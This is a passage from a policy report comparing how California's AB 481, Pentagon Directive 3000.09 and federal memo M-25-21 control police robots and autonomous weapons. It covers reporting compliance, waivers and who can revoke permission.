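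That protection depends on the policy the council approves. More than 500 departments were seeking approval for their equipment in late 2022. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that monitors the law, told Har and Lauer that many approved policies were vague about armed robots and that some departments might presume they had permission. David Chiu, who wrote the law as a state legislator, said he had not contemplated killer robots.

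#### What police have published

Most large departments have not published everything the law requires. In February and March 2026, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *Review of AB 481 noncompliance and inaccessibility issues*, checked the websites of California's 58 sheriffs and 50 largest city police departments. Only 23 of the 108 (seven sheriffs and 16 police departments) had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. At least a dozen agencies had posted no report on how they used their equipment. The California Highway Patrol, a state force, had a web page for the law in a section about COVID-19, but the page did not include a policy.

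The count of 23 may be too high, because it includes Carlsbad, whose "annual report" is only an inventory, and Los Angeles, where the city's own auditor found serious gaps. The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* concluded that the police department was failing to track grenades and tear gas effectively, or to detail when, why and how it used military equipment. Checking only whether Los Angeles had posted its reports would have missed these failures, which is a good argument for independent inspection.

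Some departments also fail to report equipment that the law covers. AB 481 names assault weapons, but dozens of sheriffs have not reported thousands of assault rifles they own, according to the American Friends Service Committee's *AFSC Report and Call for AB 481 Compliance*. If sheriffs don't report rifles, the public can't safely assume that they would report a launcher on a robot.

The AFSC campaigns against militarised policing, and its website check would miss any report that a department gave its council but did not post. But the law also requires posting, and residents who cannot find a report can hardly question it at the yearly vote. San Diego's police were among the 16 departments that had posted everything, so the council there at least had a full public record when it considered the TAC-CAT.

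#### Refusals and lawsuits

Nobody appears to keep a statewide count of how often elected officials refuse equipment under AB 481, or of lawsuits to enforce it. The best-known reversals are San Francisco's on robots using deadly force and Oakland's on robots with shotguns, though Oakland police said they would still fit robots with pepper spray. Without a count, we cannot tell whether councils usually examine requests carefully or simply approve them. Even a low number of refusals would not show that councils simply approve requests, since police may drop those they expect to lose.

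The law sets no fine for a department that fails to report. *AFSC letter to California AG Bonta on noncompliance with AB481* (American Friends Service Committee, 2024) asked the state's attorney general for guidance that would improve compliance. The California Department of Justice (2024) issued a bulletin explaining what counts as military equipment and what agencies must do, but Lindsay-Poland and Tu still found widespread failures two years later.

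At present, permission for a police robot continues after a missed report unless the council notices and votes against its own police. A legislature could fix much of this by making permission lapse automatically when a report is late. A department that wanted to keep its robot would then have a reason to publish on time.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The main American check on the armed forces is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy that requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on.

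The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The weapon needs approval again before the armed forces can field it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering. These officials can stop a badly tested weapon, but they all work for the department seeking it.

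The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the autonomous ones, which come after the first item here:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which would include most remote-controlled robots
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises
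- weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles on operations, also under supervision
- weapons that use non-lethal, "non-kinetic" force, such as jamming, against objects

Autonomous weapons are exempt from the review only if they are limited to targeting objects, such as incoming missiles. An autonomous robot that chose which people to attack would therefore need the review, even if it fired rubber bullets, but a remote-controlled robot with a rifle would not.

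Software may be a less obvious gap in supervision. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the program that assigns targets to many drones may select whom to attack. The paper's proposed definition would cover that program too. Otherwise, officials could review each drone without ever examining the software that commands them all.

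#### Waivers nobody outside can count

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It is hard to tell whether it has been one in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or that officials had waived it. The department remained quiet about reviews after it revised the policy in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

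The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The department must give the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. No notice seems to have become public, so outsiders still cannot tell how many waivers there have been, if any.

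Thirty days is also long enough in a war that the committees could learn of a waiver after the weapon had killed people. They cannot revoke the waiver themselves, but Congress as a whole could pass a law or withhold money.

#### The 2026 revision

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. Frequent reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

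Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* was published. A department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with a policy that defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator.

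A Senate committee wants to put the review into law so that the department could not weaken it by rewriting its own policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would be very important after a wrongful killing, because investigators cannot question a robot as they would a soldier.

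The bill would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The committee finished its draft in June. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong rules in the final bill.

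### Waivers for federal AI

Federal police and border agencies are subject to a different policy when they use AI: memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Because the memorandum applies to AI, it would normally not cover a robot that an officer steers and fires by remote control. It also does not bind state or city police.

An autonomous federal robot that used force on people would almost certainly be "high-impact AI", the memorandum's term for systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them for harm, train the people who run them, build in fail-safes and offer a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to do this for existing systems or stop using them.

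An agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. One permitted reason is that the practice would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The National Archives has a stricter test, which requires "exceptional circumstances" and a written explanation, National Law Review reports. Agencies must publish their waivers, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires them to send OMB information about waivers with a yearly inventory of their AI.

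Very few waivers are publicly known. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and identified one by name, at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class that tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. There seems to be no published government-wide total.

The low number of waivers is only partly reassuring, because an agency can also avoid the rules by deciding that a system is not high-impact, which does not count as a waiver. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two office assistants this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. Those decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant has little in common with an armed robot. But the agency that wants to use a system also decides how to classify it.

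The departments of Homeland Security and Justice run most federal policing and are the agencies most likely to use force. Both were among the departments that had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop checked after the deadline. Homeland Security was already using a high-impact face recognition app on people its agents photographed.

#### What national security systems escape

Memorandum M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems for intelligence, for commanding military forces, and for equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Congress probably had military weapons in mind, but a border agency could try to argue that the software in its robot is exempt because the robot is armed.

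NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The policy should match the rules for other federal AI "to the extent appropriate", which leaves its drafters much freedom. NSPM-11 also cancelled the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and the accompanying guidance, so any delay in replacing them would leave a gap. NSPM-11 creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court.

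### The three systems compared

Only AB 481 gives the decision to people outside the force that wants the robot, but police face few consequences when they fail to report. Under the federal systems, officials in the same department or agency grant permission, and the public has no reliable count of how often those officials waive the rules.

| | AB 481 | Directive 3000.09 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
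| Who grants permission | City council or county board | Three senior defence officials at each stage; the deputy secretary can waive the review | The agency's chief AI officer, for waivers |
| Who can see it | Anyone, if police post the records; 23 of 108 large agencies had posted them all | Congressional defence committees, for waivers; no public record of reviews or waivers | Anyone, if the agency publishes; no government-wide total |
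| Who can revoke it | The same elected body, at least once a year | The department's leaders, or Congress by passing a law | The chief AI officer |
| What follows a breach | The elected body must withdraw permission or require changes; no fine, and no statewide record of refusals or lawsuits | No set penalty; no public record of any sanction | The agency must stop using the system; no public count of systems stopped |
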